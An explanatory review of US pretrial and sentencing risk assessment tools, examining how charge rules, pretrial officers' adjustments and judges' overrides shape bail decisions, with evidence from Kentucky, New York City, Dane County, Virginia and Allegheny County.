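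The 27.4% figure doesn't show that police inflated the charges in that share of cases. Prosecutors drop sound charges in plea deals, and some guilty people go free because the evidence falls just short. The study also counted people as not convicted if they pleaded guilty only in a separate case. When the researchers removed these cases, the numbers fell but the overall pattern stayed the same. The study may also miss some overcharging, because an inflated charge can lead to a conviction by strengthening prosecutors' position in plea talks. One of the study's three authors, Chesa Boudin, worked for the public defender.

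Nobody can know at booking which charges will end in conviction. A comparison with the charges the district attorney filed two days later would be more useful to a court, because staff could rerun the assessment then.

The study also found that the charge rules and the matrix interact. Black defendants were more likely than others to receive automatic recommendations that would not have applied under the conviction charges (24.5% versus 18.1%). Yet the share whose final recommendation became stricter was almost the same, at 27.2% and 27.5%. Black defendants were more likely to start with a high recommendation from the matrix, so an extra charge often could raise it only slightly or not at all. If the city made its matrix more lenient, more of them would start lower, and the difference in charges could appear in the final recommendations. A reviewer who tested the new matrix without the charge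 rules would miss this effect.

### What pretrial officers change

Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, studied the officers who prepare these assessments. She interviewed 26 people in 11 states, most of them in places that said they were using risk tools to reduce jail populations. She then interviewed 48 people in Virginia, where she visited eight jurisdictions, shadowed officers and watched bail hearings. All of Virginia's pretrial agencies use the same state tool, which is separate from the PSA and includes an interview with the defendant, usually in jail.

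Virginia officers can formally override the tool's recommendation if they explain their reasons in writing. Under state guidelines, they should do this in no more than 15% of cases. Riley uses "override" more broadly, to include anything an officer does to shape the inputs or the recommendation.

Vague definitions are one reason officers can score the same defendant differently. One item in the tool is whether the defendant has a job. One officer counted any work that filled 20 hours a week, including informal work, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and did not count odd jobs. Under the state manual, past drug treatment is a sign of a history of drug abuse, with no limit on how far back officers should look.

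Other changes are deliberate. When a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, one officer would go back to the answers on employment and drugs and "play with it and change it to see where it falls". The officer said this usually made no difference to the recommendation. In the few cases where it did, the officer sometimes kept the change.

Riley describes overrides by four attributes: whether a rule or policy governs them (formality), whether they leave a record tied to the officer (traceability), who can see them (observability), and whether they break an explicit rule (enforceability). Three of the practices she found differ on all four:

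| | Formal override | Written comments to the judge | Changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | State policy allows it | The state form has space for them | No policy allows it |
| Traceability | Recorded, with reasons | Recorded, but not as an override | No record of an override |
| Observability | The court sees it | The court sees them | Usually only the officer knows |
| Enforceability | The 15% limit applies | The limit doesn't apply | Vague definitions make a breach hard to prove |

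Virginia's 15% limit on overrides gives officers a reason to express disagreement in ways that the state doesn't count. Riley found that some used written comments to get around it. An agency could therefore report an override rate below 15% even if its officers were influencing many more cases. The limit is also weakly enforced. One officer who often overrode the tool told Riley that the state had questioned him but never punished him.

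Officers had different reasons for overriding. One thought that a homeless person who used heroin every day was safer in jail, although the tool measures the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, not overdose. Another was cautious about people facing a serious first charge because, without a record, so much about them was unknown. Several worried about blame. One always recommended against bond in rape cases and preferred to "let the judge override me", so that nobody could hold the pretrial office responsible if the person committed another crime.

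A missing score can also harm a defendant. Pretrial officers in one Virginia jurisdiction suspected that jail staff sometimes falsely reported that defendants had refused the interview, to avoid arranging it. A public defender told Riley that courts then held the supposed refusal against the defendant.

Most of this happens in jails and offices before the hearing, so the public never sees it. The judge gets a finished report and can't tell that an officer tried two answers before choosing one. Riley's interviews establish that these practices exist, though some officers refused to override the tool at all. The interviews can't show how common the practices are or whether they lead to more detention overall.

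Kentucky removes some of this discretion by calculating PSA scores in state-run call centres, without needing an interview. But its officers write reports on defendants' finances, past conduct and drug use, and can use these reports to persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation.

### When people ignore the tool

A recommendation that staff leave unchanged still has no effect if the judge doesn't read it. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission, about a risk tool introduced in 2020. The tool is for sentencing, not pretrial release. Only two of the judges regularly consulted it, and neither could remember it changing a decision.

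Its settings explain much of this. After years of public criticism, the commission did not show judges the risk score. People with low or high scores got the words "Additional Information" on a form, which meant the judge should consider ordering a background report. Everyone else got "NA". The judges already had habits about when to order these reports, and nearly half did not find the reports useful. Some didn't know where on the form to look. One phoned a supervisor during the interview because they didn't believe the county had such a tool.

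Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, but she expected those who did to know more about risk tools than most. The commission's figures also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports. The tool still satisfied a 2010 law requiring the state to adopt one. Its output appeared automatically on a form judges routinely received, so anyone checking the paperwork would have found it in use.

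Critics who thought the tool was racist partly succeeded, because they weakened it before it could do much harm. A small effect on decisions doesn't always show that a risk score is useless, because judges may never have seen the score, as in Pennsylvania.

### Should the matrix be local?

Detention law differs between states, and local areas differ in the supervision they can provide and the risk they will tolerate. The developer advises keeping detention out of the matrix, partly because state law determines who is eligible for detention. According to Lum and colleagues, the developer also moved charge-based rules from the formal process into optional guidance. Jurisdictions could keep the older version, and San Francisco was still using it in 2020.

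The same score can also mean different levels of risk in different places. In the developer's data, 55% of people with the highest score for a new arrest were rearrested before trial. The Appeal found that the figure was 24% in Cook County. Of people released there with a violence flag, 1% faced a new violent charge, compared with 3% in a study of Kentucky. Differences in whom judges release explain some of this, but a single national matrix would still treat people with very different risks the same.

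That argument supports local matrices only if officials base them on local results. San Francisco's courts, sheriff and district attorney wrote the city's matrix as a policy document, according to the California Policy Lab's *Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in San Francisco*. State law requires regular validation of the risk tool, and the study tests how well the PSA predicts missed court dates and new arrests. A good result doesn't show that people who score 3 should report monthly, or that everyone charged with robbery should stay in jail.

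Faddoul and colleagues want to abolish automatic recommendations based on charges. They argue that such recommendations put human intuition back into a tool meant to test it, and that judges can see a murder charge for themselves. A defender of them could reply that risk depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. A 2% chance of a killing may matter more than a 20% chance of a shoplifting arrest, and the PSA's scores don't make that distinction.

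I think that is a reasonable basis for some charge-based rules, but not for presenting their results as the output of a risk assessment. Lum and colleagues warn that judges may think the charge itself has raised the person's measured risk. San Francisco's public defender's office told Faddoul and colleagues that judges followed recommendations against release more than 90% of the time, so the misunderstanding could affect their decisions. A court can reduce it by printing the reason next to the recommendation. Since 2022, New Jersey has named the relevant law in recommendations made under its gun rule.

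## How often do judges override pretrial tools, and what does the rate show?

In Kentucky, the median judge rejects about two-thirds of recommendations to release people without money bail, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. San Francisco's judges reportedly follow over 90% of recommendations against release. The two rates cover opposite kinds of advice, so they don't show that San Francisco's judges trust their tool more. In New York City felony cases, judges nearly always follow recommendations against release but often reject recommendations to release.

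### Two courts with the same override rate

In an invented example, two courts each get 1,000 recommendations from the same tool, 800 for release and 200 for detention. The judges in each court override 250 of them, so both courts report an override rate of 25%.

| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher overrides | 240 of 800 (30%) | 125 of 800 (16%) |
| More lenient overrides | 10 of 200 (5%) | 125 of 200 (63%) |
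| All overrides | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| People detained | 430 | 200 |

If the judges had followed every recommendation, each court would have detained 200 people. Court A detained more than twice that many. Court B detained exactly 200, so its total looks as though the judges followed the tool, but the tool had recommended releasing 125 of those people.

The choice of denominator can also change how common overrides seem. Court A could truthfully report that harsher overrides occur in 24% of its cases, that its judges reject 30% of release recommendations, or that 56% of the people it detains had been recommended for release.

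### Kentucky after 2011

A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 recommended release without money bail for everyone the state's risk tool rated low or moderate. The tool was Kentucky's own points system, not the PSA. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes how judges used it. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a pretrial officer phoned a judge and described the defendant, the alleged offence and the risk level. The defendant was not on the call, no prosecutor had reviewed the charges, and the judge decided within a few minutes. Judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, but saying "flight risk" to the officer was enough.

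The legislature set a cut-off far more lenient than the judges' earlier practice. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had released only 32% of defendants without money bail before the law. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching their practice would have covered only scores below 4, while the law covered scores below 14.

Judges who kept releasing people without money bail at the same rate as before would therefore have had to reject 64% of the new recommendations, even if everyone they had been releasing that way was low or moderate risk. The median judge's actual override rate, about two-thirds, is close to that, although a median across judges is not the same as a share of all cases.

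The law changed decisions at first. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson. More than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that "judges were going back to their prior ways."

Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac give a smaller figure in their report for the American Constitution Society: the pretrial release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 37 points, to 100%.

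The two increases measure different things. A defendant who pays money bail also counts as released, so a judge who stops requiring it may save that person a payment without increasing the number released. An override in Kentucky often didn't keep the defendant in jail, because the judge had required money bail and some defendants could pay it.

### New York City, 2021 to 2023

*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compares judges' decisions with the tool's recommendations in 251,917 arraignments, the hearings at which judges first decide on release. The tool estimates only how likely a person is to return to court, because state law doesn't allow judges to set bail on the ground that someone seems dangerous. It scores people from 0 to 25, with higher scores for those more likely to return.

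The software then recommends for or against release on recognizance, which means release without bail or supervision. For people in between, its output is "consider all options".

| | Violent felonies | Nonviolent felonies | Misdemeanors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people the tool recommended for release | 79% | 77% | 92% |
| Judges followed recommendations for release | 30% | 51% | 83% |
| Judges followed recommendations against release | 96% | 89% | 75% |

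Misdemeanors made up two-thirds of the cases, so the overall rate at which judges followed release recommendations comes to roughly 70%. If the city published only that number, nobody could tell that judges departed from most release recommendations in violent felony cases.

When the tool recommended release for someone charged with a violent felony, judges set bail or ordered detention in 41% of cases. They departed from the recommendation in about another 29% of cases, nearly always by ordering supervised release. The override rate is therefore 70% if it includes every condition a judge added, but at most 41% if it includes only decisions that kept people in jail.

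The recommendation "consider all options" rules nothing out, and neither does ICE's "supervisor to determine", so Goh and colleagues could not count any decision as a departure from "consider all options".

The city has adjusted the recommendations to suit judges' caution. For scores from 12 to 18, the recommendation depends on the charge, and a person accused of a violent felony needs a higher score to be recommended for release. Judges still departed from release recommendations most often in violent cases.

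The rate also depends on who comes to court. Manhattan's judges had the lowest or second-lowest rate of following release recommendations for every type of charge. But people arrested in Manhattan had more prior convictions and lower scores than people elsewhere. Once Goh and colleagues adjusted for such differences, Staten Island's judges had the lowest rate and Manhattan's ranked in the middle.

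Other differences between boroughs remained after the adjustment. In nonviolent felony cases, Bronx judges followed 72% of recommendations for release, compared with around 40% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. But they followed only 67% of recommendations against release, compared with at least 91% in every other borough. Bronx judges therefore seem to have released more people whatever the tool recommended, rather than being more willing to follow its advice.

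Between 2021 and 2023, the share of release recommendations that Queens judges followed fell from 38% to 27% for violent felonies and from 50% to 40% for nonviolent ones. The city had introduced the current version of the tool in late 2019, so a change in the tool doesn't explain the drop. The judges may have become stricter, or the cases may have changed.

A court's average can also hide large differences between its judges. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time.

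New York's figures leave out some of the least serious cases. When someone is accused of a misdemeanor or the lowest class of felony, police can issue a ticket to appear in court later. They did so in 24% of such cases in 2022, and the people ticketed never get a score. If police issued more tickets, judges' measured agreement with the tool would probably fall, because judges would see fewer easy cases.

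Goh and colleagues also could not tell whether judges had looked at the recommendation before deciding, so they use the term "alignment". A judge who never read the assessment would still agree with it in many cases and disagree in others without meaning to override it.

### What judges would have decided anyway

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured how often overrides happen. The county began using the PSA in 2017. From the middle of that year to the end of 2019, it gave the tool's output to court commissioners in a randomly selected half of first hearings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, including two years of follow-up.

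At these hearings, a commissioner chooses between cash bail and a "signature bond", which releases the defendant without payment. Court staff numbered the cases in order of arrival and, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), gave the commissioner a printout if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout showed the PSA scores, the recommendation from the county's matrix, and the age and criminal history used to calculate the scores. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer could see the assessment too.

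Researchers could also work out what the tool would have recommended in the other half of cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this for 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data:

| | Commissioner saw the PSA | Commissioner did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 948 | 943 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 75.5% | 69.9% |
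| Decision was more lenient | 17.1% | 20.7% |
| Decision was harsher | 7.4% | 9.4% |

Commissioners agreed with the PSA about 70% of the time without knowing what it recommended. Showing them the printout raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The agreement rate of about three in four in cases with a printout therefore doesn't show how often commissioners relied on the PSA.

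(The review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi states that judges who received the PSA followed it 70% of the time. That figure matches the group that did not receive it.)

In Dane County, unlike in Kentucky and New York, commissioners who disagreed with the tool were mostly more lenient than it was. Those who saw the PSA printout rejected 162 of its 335 recommendations for cash bail (48%), but only 70 of its 613 recommendations for a signature bond (11%). Without the printout, their decisions differed from 57% of the cash bail recommendations and 15% of the signature bond recommendations, so the printout brought them somewhat closer to the tool on both.

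When commissioners had the printout, they departed from 24.5% of all recommendations, almost the same rate as in the two invented courts. Their departures reduced the number of people facing cash bail from the 335 the tool recommended to 243.

An override is a departure from a recommendation, and local officials decide what the recommendation will be. Kentucky's legislature recommended far more release than its judges were used to granting. Dane County's matrix recommended cash bail more often than its commissioners wanted to impose it. These overrides therefore don't show that Kentucky's judges are harsh or that Dane County's commissioners are lenient.

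The trial may slightly understate the PSA's influence. It randomised cases rather than commissioners, so the same commissioner could handle cases with and without a printout. Commissioners had also been using the tool for about a month before the trial began. If they had learned roughly what it would recommend, they could have applied that knowledge to cases without a printout.

The final report also found that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations when commissioners had the PSA. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for a new arrest, 58% got a signature bond when the commissioner did not have the PSA, compared with 45% when the commissioner did. Most of the difference came from bail of $500 or less, which was set in 19% of these cases without the PSA and 30% with it, while the share given higher bail hardly changed.

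None of this significantly changed how many days people spent in jail, how often they missed court dates or how often they were arrested again. Griffin and colleagues think the most likely reasons are that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County and that bail deterred very few people. They estimate that it affected the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If they are right, persuading commissioners to follow the tool more often would have raised the agreement rate but changed little else.

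However, the printout may have made decisions more uniform. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) found in the first year's data that the type and amount of bail varied much less when commissioners had the printout. An override rate can't show this because it records whether each decision matched the recommendation, not how much the decisions varied.

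### What judges know that the tool does not

The PSA uses very little information about a case. In Dane County, the commissioner also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the defence lawyer sometimes described how long the defendant had lived in the area and whether they had a job or family there. The PSA uses none of this, so a commissioner could accept its scores as accurate for people with a similar record and still think this defendant was different.

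Researchers find it hard to check such reasons afterwards, because much of what a judge hears is never entered in a database. *Triage Score* (2026), however, describes a later trial of the PSA in Utah in which judges made their first release decision from electronic files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files. The researchers can therefore compare cases in which judges had the same information.

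Some judges depart from a tool because they give more weight to facts it has already counted. In New York, judges were roughly half as likely to follow a release recommendation for people without a current address as for people with stable housing. They also followed these recommendations less often for people with earlier warrants or convictions. All of these facts had already lowered the person's score. RAND found that judges who departed from recommendations often penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the tool did.

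A judge may also be worried about something the tool doesn't predict. In violent felony cases, New York's judges followed 48% of release recommendations for people charged with assault but only 11% for those facing gun charges. The tool was built to estimate whether someone will return to court, which is little help to a judge who fears a shooting. State law does not allow bail for that reason, but since 2022 it has required judges to consider any history of using or possessing guns and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm, and these instructions are hard to reconcile.

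Judges also hear from prosecutors, who can ask for bail in New York. Each of the five boroughs has its own district attorney, with their own policies, which may explain part of the difference between boroughs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If that is still true in some courts, a judge who departs from the tool may be agreeing with the prosecutor.

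### Blame and elections

If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, everyone can see the mistake, but a mistaken detention stays hidden because of the selective labels problem. Judges therefore have a reason to be stricter than their own risk estimate justifies. The pretrial officers Riley interviewed in Virginia also worried about being visibly wrong about a release.

Albright puts this into a simple model. A judge releases a defendant without money bail if

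chance of misconduct × blame for it < chance of detention × cost of detention

where misconduct means a missed court date or a new arrest, and the judge gets no blame for misconduct after setting money bail.

For example, suppose a defendant has a 10% chance of misconduct, and the judge would take 20 units of blame if it happened after release. The expected blame from release is 2. Money bail would keep this defendant in jail half the time, which the judge counts as a loss of 3 units, so the expected loss from bail is 1.5 and the judge sets bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. The judge can point to that recommendation if misconduct occurs, so the blame falls to 12 units. The expected blame is now 1.2, and the judge releases the defendant, although the estimated risk is still 10%.

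Albright could use Kentucky's law to test this idea because judges there already heard each defendant's risk level before June 2011. The law added a recommendation but no new information about risk. If judges cared only about the prediction, their decisions should have stayed the same.

Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013, using high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, as the comparison group. The recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants. For people just below the cut-off, the rate rose by about 50% from its earlier level.

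This is good evidence that a recommendation can influence judges separately from the score behind it. It is weaker evidence about blame, since judges may have felt that they ought to do what the legislature asked. The data also cover less than three months before the law, so it is hard to rule out a trend that had already begun.

The model also implies that judges take the greatest risk when they release someone against a recommendation. After a man released on low bail in Milwaukee killed six people, the district attorney faced calls for removal, and critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. A judge facing reelection has reason to fear a similar reaction, which may partly explain why New York's judges followed 96% of recommendations against release in violent felony cases. But this fear doesn't determine decisions everywhere, since Dane County's commissioners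 rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail.

Other evidence suggests that public attention affects judges. Albright cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. That arrest would not have changed the tool's scores for the people appearing before those judges.

Judges can also use a tool to defend a decision they would have made anyway. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) describes judges in US pretrial hearings who use scores selectively for this purpose. New York judges have used the bail law similarly, routinely telling courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

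A judge who mentions the score only when it supports the decision will look in the records like someone who often follows the tool. The same judge's overrides may carry a brief reason such as "flight risk", even where the tool rated that risk low. To find out whether the score influenced a decision, a court could ask judges to write down what they intend to do before they see the score.

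## Do overrides correct the tool's errors or add new ones?

In August 2018 a judge in Fayette County, Kentucky, set bail at $7,500 for a man facing drug, traffic and gun charges (McKay, *Who decides?*, 2025). He couldn't pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Because he stayed in jail, nobody can find out whether he would have come to court if released.

This is the selective labels problem, and it complicates every attempt to judge overrides. For example, a judge might receive 100 recommendations for release, follow 80 of them and detain the other 20 people. Of the 80 people she releases, 8 (10%) miss court. The table gives three possibilities for the 20 people she detains (all the figures are invented).

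| Of the 20 detained, would have missed court | Missed-court rate if all 100 had gone free | How well she chose whom to detain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | Well: they were much riskier than the rest |
| 2 | 10% | No better than drawing 20 names from a hat |
| 0 | 8% | Worse than drawing names from a hat |

The court's records look the same in all three cases, and comparing her with a colleague doesn't settle the matter either. If he detains 40 of 100 people and only 5% of those he releases miss court, he may be better at spotting risk or just stricter.

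A judge may detain people because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat in the police report. If she reads those signs correctly, the people she detains would have behaved worse than released people with the same score. An estimate that assumes the two groups would have behaved alike therefore understates how much her overrides helped.

### Learning from who gets which judge

Many courts give each case to whichever judge is on duty, so over hundreds of cases every judge sees roughly the same mix of defendants. Some judges release far more of them than others. Researchers can use the cases of a judge who releases nearly everyone to see how nearly all defendants behave after release, including those a stricter judge would have detained.

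If no judge is that lenient, researchers can extend the pattern from the judges they have. Suppose that 12% of the low-scoring defendants released get into trouble when judges release 80% of them, and 13% do when judges release 90%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group, including people whom most judges would have detained. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used judge assignment to estimate the average risk of defendants of different races in New York City.

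Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, use the same idea to compare judges with a risk tool. They count a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends as misconduct, and for each judge they calculate:

cost of discretion = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate among people the tool would have released

Each judge is compared with the tool at the judge's own release rate, so if she releases 85% of defendants, the tool releases the 85% with the lowest scores. A judge who agrees with the tool's ranking and only wants a stricter cut-off therefore releases the same people as the tool, and her decisions count as no worse. They count as worse only if she ranks defendants less accurately than the tool does.

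The method assumes that defendants are assigned to judges almost at random. This is plausible in the court that Angelova and colleagues studied, which ran day and night with judges in rotation, and where judges working similar shifts got similar defendants. The method also assumes that the line keeps its shape beyond the most lenient judges, and that judges aim only to prevent misconduct, as the law there requires.

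The comparison also rests on the assumption that a defendant would behave the same way whichever judge granted release. That would be wrong if some judges set conditions, such as drug treatment, that prevent misconduct.

Despite these assumptions, judge assignment narrows the estimate considerably. Without it, Angelova and colleagues could have said only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the tool.

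### Sixty-two judges in one city

The study covers 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool was a points system that scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for people with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases, sometimes to detain and sometimes to release.

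Angelova and colleagues (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) found that about 90% of the judges had a higher misconduct rate among the defendants they released than the tool would have had at the same release rate. On average the difference was 2.4 percentage points, or roughly 15% more misconduct.

They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than a random draw would have, but this figure is much less certain. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

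On average, 83 out of every 100 defendants went free at some point, and about 13 of those missed court or were arrested again. If all 100 had gone free, an estimated 14 to 15 would have missed court or been arrested again. Releasing the other 17 would have added only one or two cases of misconduct, a rate of about 9%, compared with 16% among the people judges did release. Given the margin of error, the rate for the 17 could be anything from zero to about 20%. But if judges had been good at picking out dangerous people, that rate should have been well above 16%.

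People released against the tool's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be arrested again than people released on its advice. This shows that high scorers are riskier, as the tool predicted, but not that the lenient overrides were mistakes, because the judges may have released the safest of the high scorers.

The judges may have been pursuing a different goal, such as preventing violence even if that meant more missed court dates. To check this, Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis for new violent offences alone, and again with each kind of misconduct weighted by its cost to society. In the weighted version, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. They also tried extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assuming the best or worst about everyone beyond that point, and at least 87% of judges still did worse.

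The 90% figure comes from one city, and a different method gives a less dramatic result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 study by Rambachan that used another set of bail decisions and assumed less about what judges want. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Because this is a minimum, it doesn't contradict the 90% figure, but it shows how much that figure depends on its assumptions. In Rambachan's study, replacing judges only in the kinds of cases where they made those mistakes improved decisions, while replacing them in all cases gave ambiguous results.

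The judges' tool was a simple points system. Angelova and colleagues trained a machine-learned model on the same facts about defendants, and the misconduct rate under that model was only 0.4 percentage points lower than under the points system. In that city, how judges used their discretion mattered more than whether the model was simple or advanced.

### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of the judges did better than the tool. Most judges had too few cases to identify that 10% with confidence, so the researchers split the judges into those who very probably did worse than the tool and everyone else. The first group's misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points above the tool's, and the second group's was 1.5 points below it. These differences weren't just luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too.

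Better and weaker judges overrode the tool at similar rates, at similar scores and for people with similar records, but they used information outside the score differently. Weaker judges were less willing than better judges to release people who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or about whom a pretrial officer had noted a specific danger, even though those facts predicted misconduct.

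Weaker judges also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often than better judges did for defendants with the same score. Better judges more often ordered supervision (by 13 points), drug or alcohol conditions (by 9) and no contact with the victim (by 7). They may have succeeded because they were better at predicting who would cause trouble, or because their conditions stopped some people from causing it. A court that wanted to copy them would need to know which, because it could order more treatment without changing how judges assess risk.

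Weaker and better judges also reacted differently after handling the case of someone arrested for a murder or another violent felony while on pretrial release. Angelova and colleagues found that the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. A different judge had usually released the person arrested, so the case gave almost no information about the next defendant. Across all the judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. The people released during those shifts behaved no better than usual.

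The researchers also surveyed 28 of the judges about how they decide whether to set money bail. The better judges put more weight on mental health, addiction and what the defendant could afford, and less on race and other demographic facts. Experience, political party and a law degree made no measurable difference. Judges who had been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

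### Judges who release more people

RAND researchers sorted judges by how often they followed recommendations to release. The judges who followed them most released more than three times as many people as the judges who followed them least, yet the two groups' defendants had the same recidivism rate. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the tool more.

The recidivism rate covers everyone assigned to a judge, including the people who stayed in jail. This avoids the selective labels problem, because a judge can't improve the rate by leaving detained people out of the count. If the two groups of judges saw similar defendants, the extra detention did not measurably improve safety. This may be because jail only delays some offences, or because losing a job or a home while in jail makes people more likely to offend after release.

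However, the comparison reflects leniency more than the quality of the tool. A judge who released everybody without looking at the scores would follow every release recommendation. RAND's result is good evidence that many harsher overrides were unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the tool ranked people well.

Releasing people without a judge's decision can also have drawbacks. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. Total hours in detention fell by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. So some of the decisions the programme replaced had been getting people to court. Whether the better attendance was worth the extra jail time is a value judgement, like choosing a cut-off.

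### Same score, different race

Albright found that Kentucky's 2011 law widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because white defendants gained more from its recommendation of release without money bail.

Such a gap can arise even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. In the example below, each judge follows the recommendation equally often for both races, but the judge in the county with more Black defendants follows it less often.

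| | White defendants | Black defendants | Released without bail, both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 90 | 10 | 60% |
| County B | 50 | 50 | 30% |
| Released in both counties together | 69 of 140 (49%) | 21 of 60 (35%) | |

The invented state's 14-point gap is due entirely to where people live. In the 2024 version of the Kentucky paper, Albright concludes that differences between judges were also the main cause of the real gap. Judges who served populations with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises a 2019 version of the research as finding two causes: judges in whiter counties followed the tool more, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

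The cause of the racial gap doesn't change the result for a Black defendant in County B, but it does change the remedy. If a judge treats people with the same score differently because of race, the court has to deal with that judge. Retraining individual judges to be even-handed would not change the gap if it exists because whole counties ignore the recommendation.

Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places felt the recommendation gave them less protection from political criticism. Those places may also differ in crime, jail space or court workload, so this explanation remains a guess.

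(Albright has since revised a figure from the same research. A 2025 version estimates that the recommendation itself raised release without bail by 30% to 40% for people near the cut-off, rather than 50%. The law also told judges to consider the risk level, which they seem to have ignored in about a fifth of cases before.)

Figures from a whole city or state can't separate the two causes. In violent felony cases across New York City's five boroughs combined, judges released 43% of white defendants recommended for release, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 26% of Black defendants, according to the Pretrial Justice Institute (2025).

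*An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) examined 1,990 cases from a single county, Prince William County, Virginia, so differences between counties can't explain its results. In its reconstruction, the state's tool recommended detention for 7% of white and 19% of Black defendants, while the court detained 45% and 59%. The court therefore detained at least 41% of the white defendants and at least 50% of the Black defendants whom the tool would have released. The tool's advice was already unequal, and overrides added to the difference. Some of that difference may reflect facts about the cases that the tool didn't score.

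Hochstedler Webb and colleagues estimate wrongful detention rates of 39.7% for white defendants and 51.4% for Black defendants. Because the county's data didn't record who missed court or reoffended, they treated the tool's advice and the judge's decision as two imperfect measurements of the true outcome and used a statistical model to infer the errors. Such estimates depend heavily on the model.

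In the mid-Atlantic city, where outcomes were available, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps among equally risky defendants than the tool would have. These judges also tended to be more accurate, so fairness and accuracy did not conflict there.

### When staff saw past a faulty score

The best evidence that people can catch a tool's mistakes comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20. The score estimated the risk that a child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. Staff then decided whether to investigate. If the removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without one.

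For more than a year, a technical fault gave the model some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's real history. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the decisions staff had made.

| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases the tool labelled mandatory | 66% |
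| Cases it labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | around 30% |

Staff were about twice as likely to investigate a case with a middling displayed score if the true score was higher. They also investigated the most serious cases at about the same rate whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The investigations mostly supported their decisions. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose middling score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

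They were worse at catching scores that were too high. They still investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, and they showed little sign of discounting inflated scores below the top range. Human review therefore protected families wrongly rated as risky less than it protected children wrongly rated as safe.

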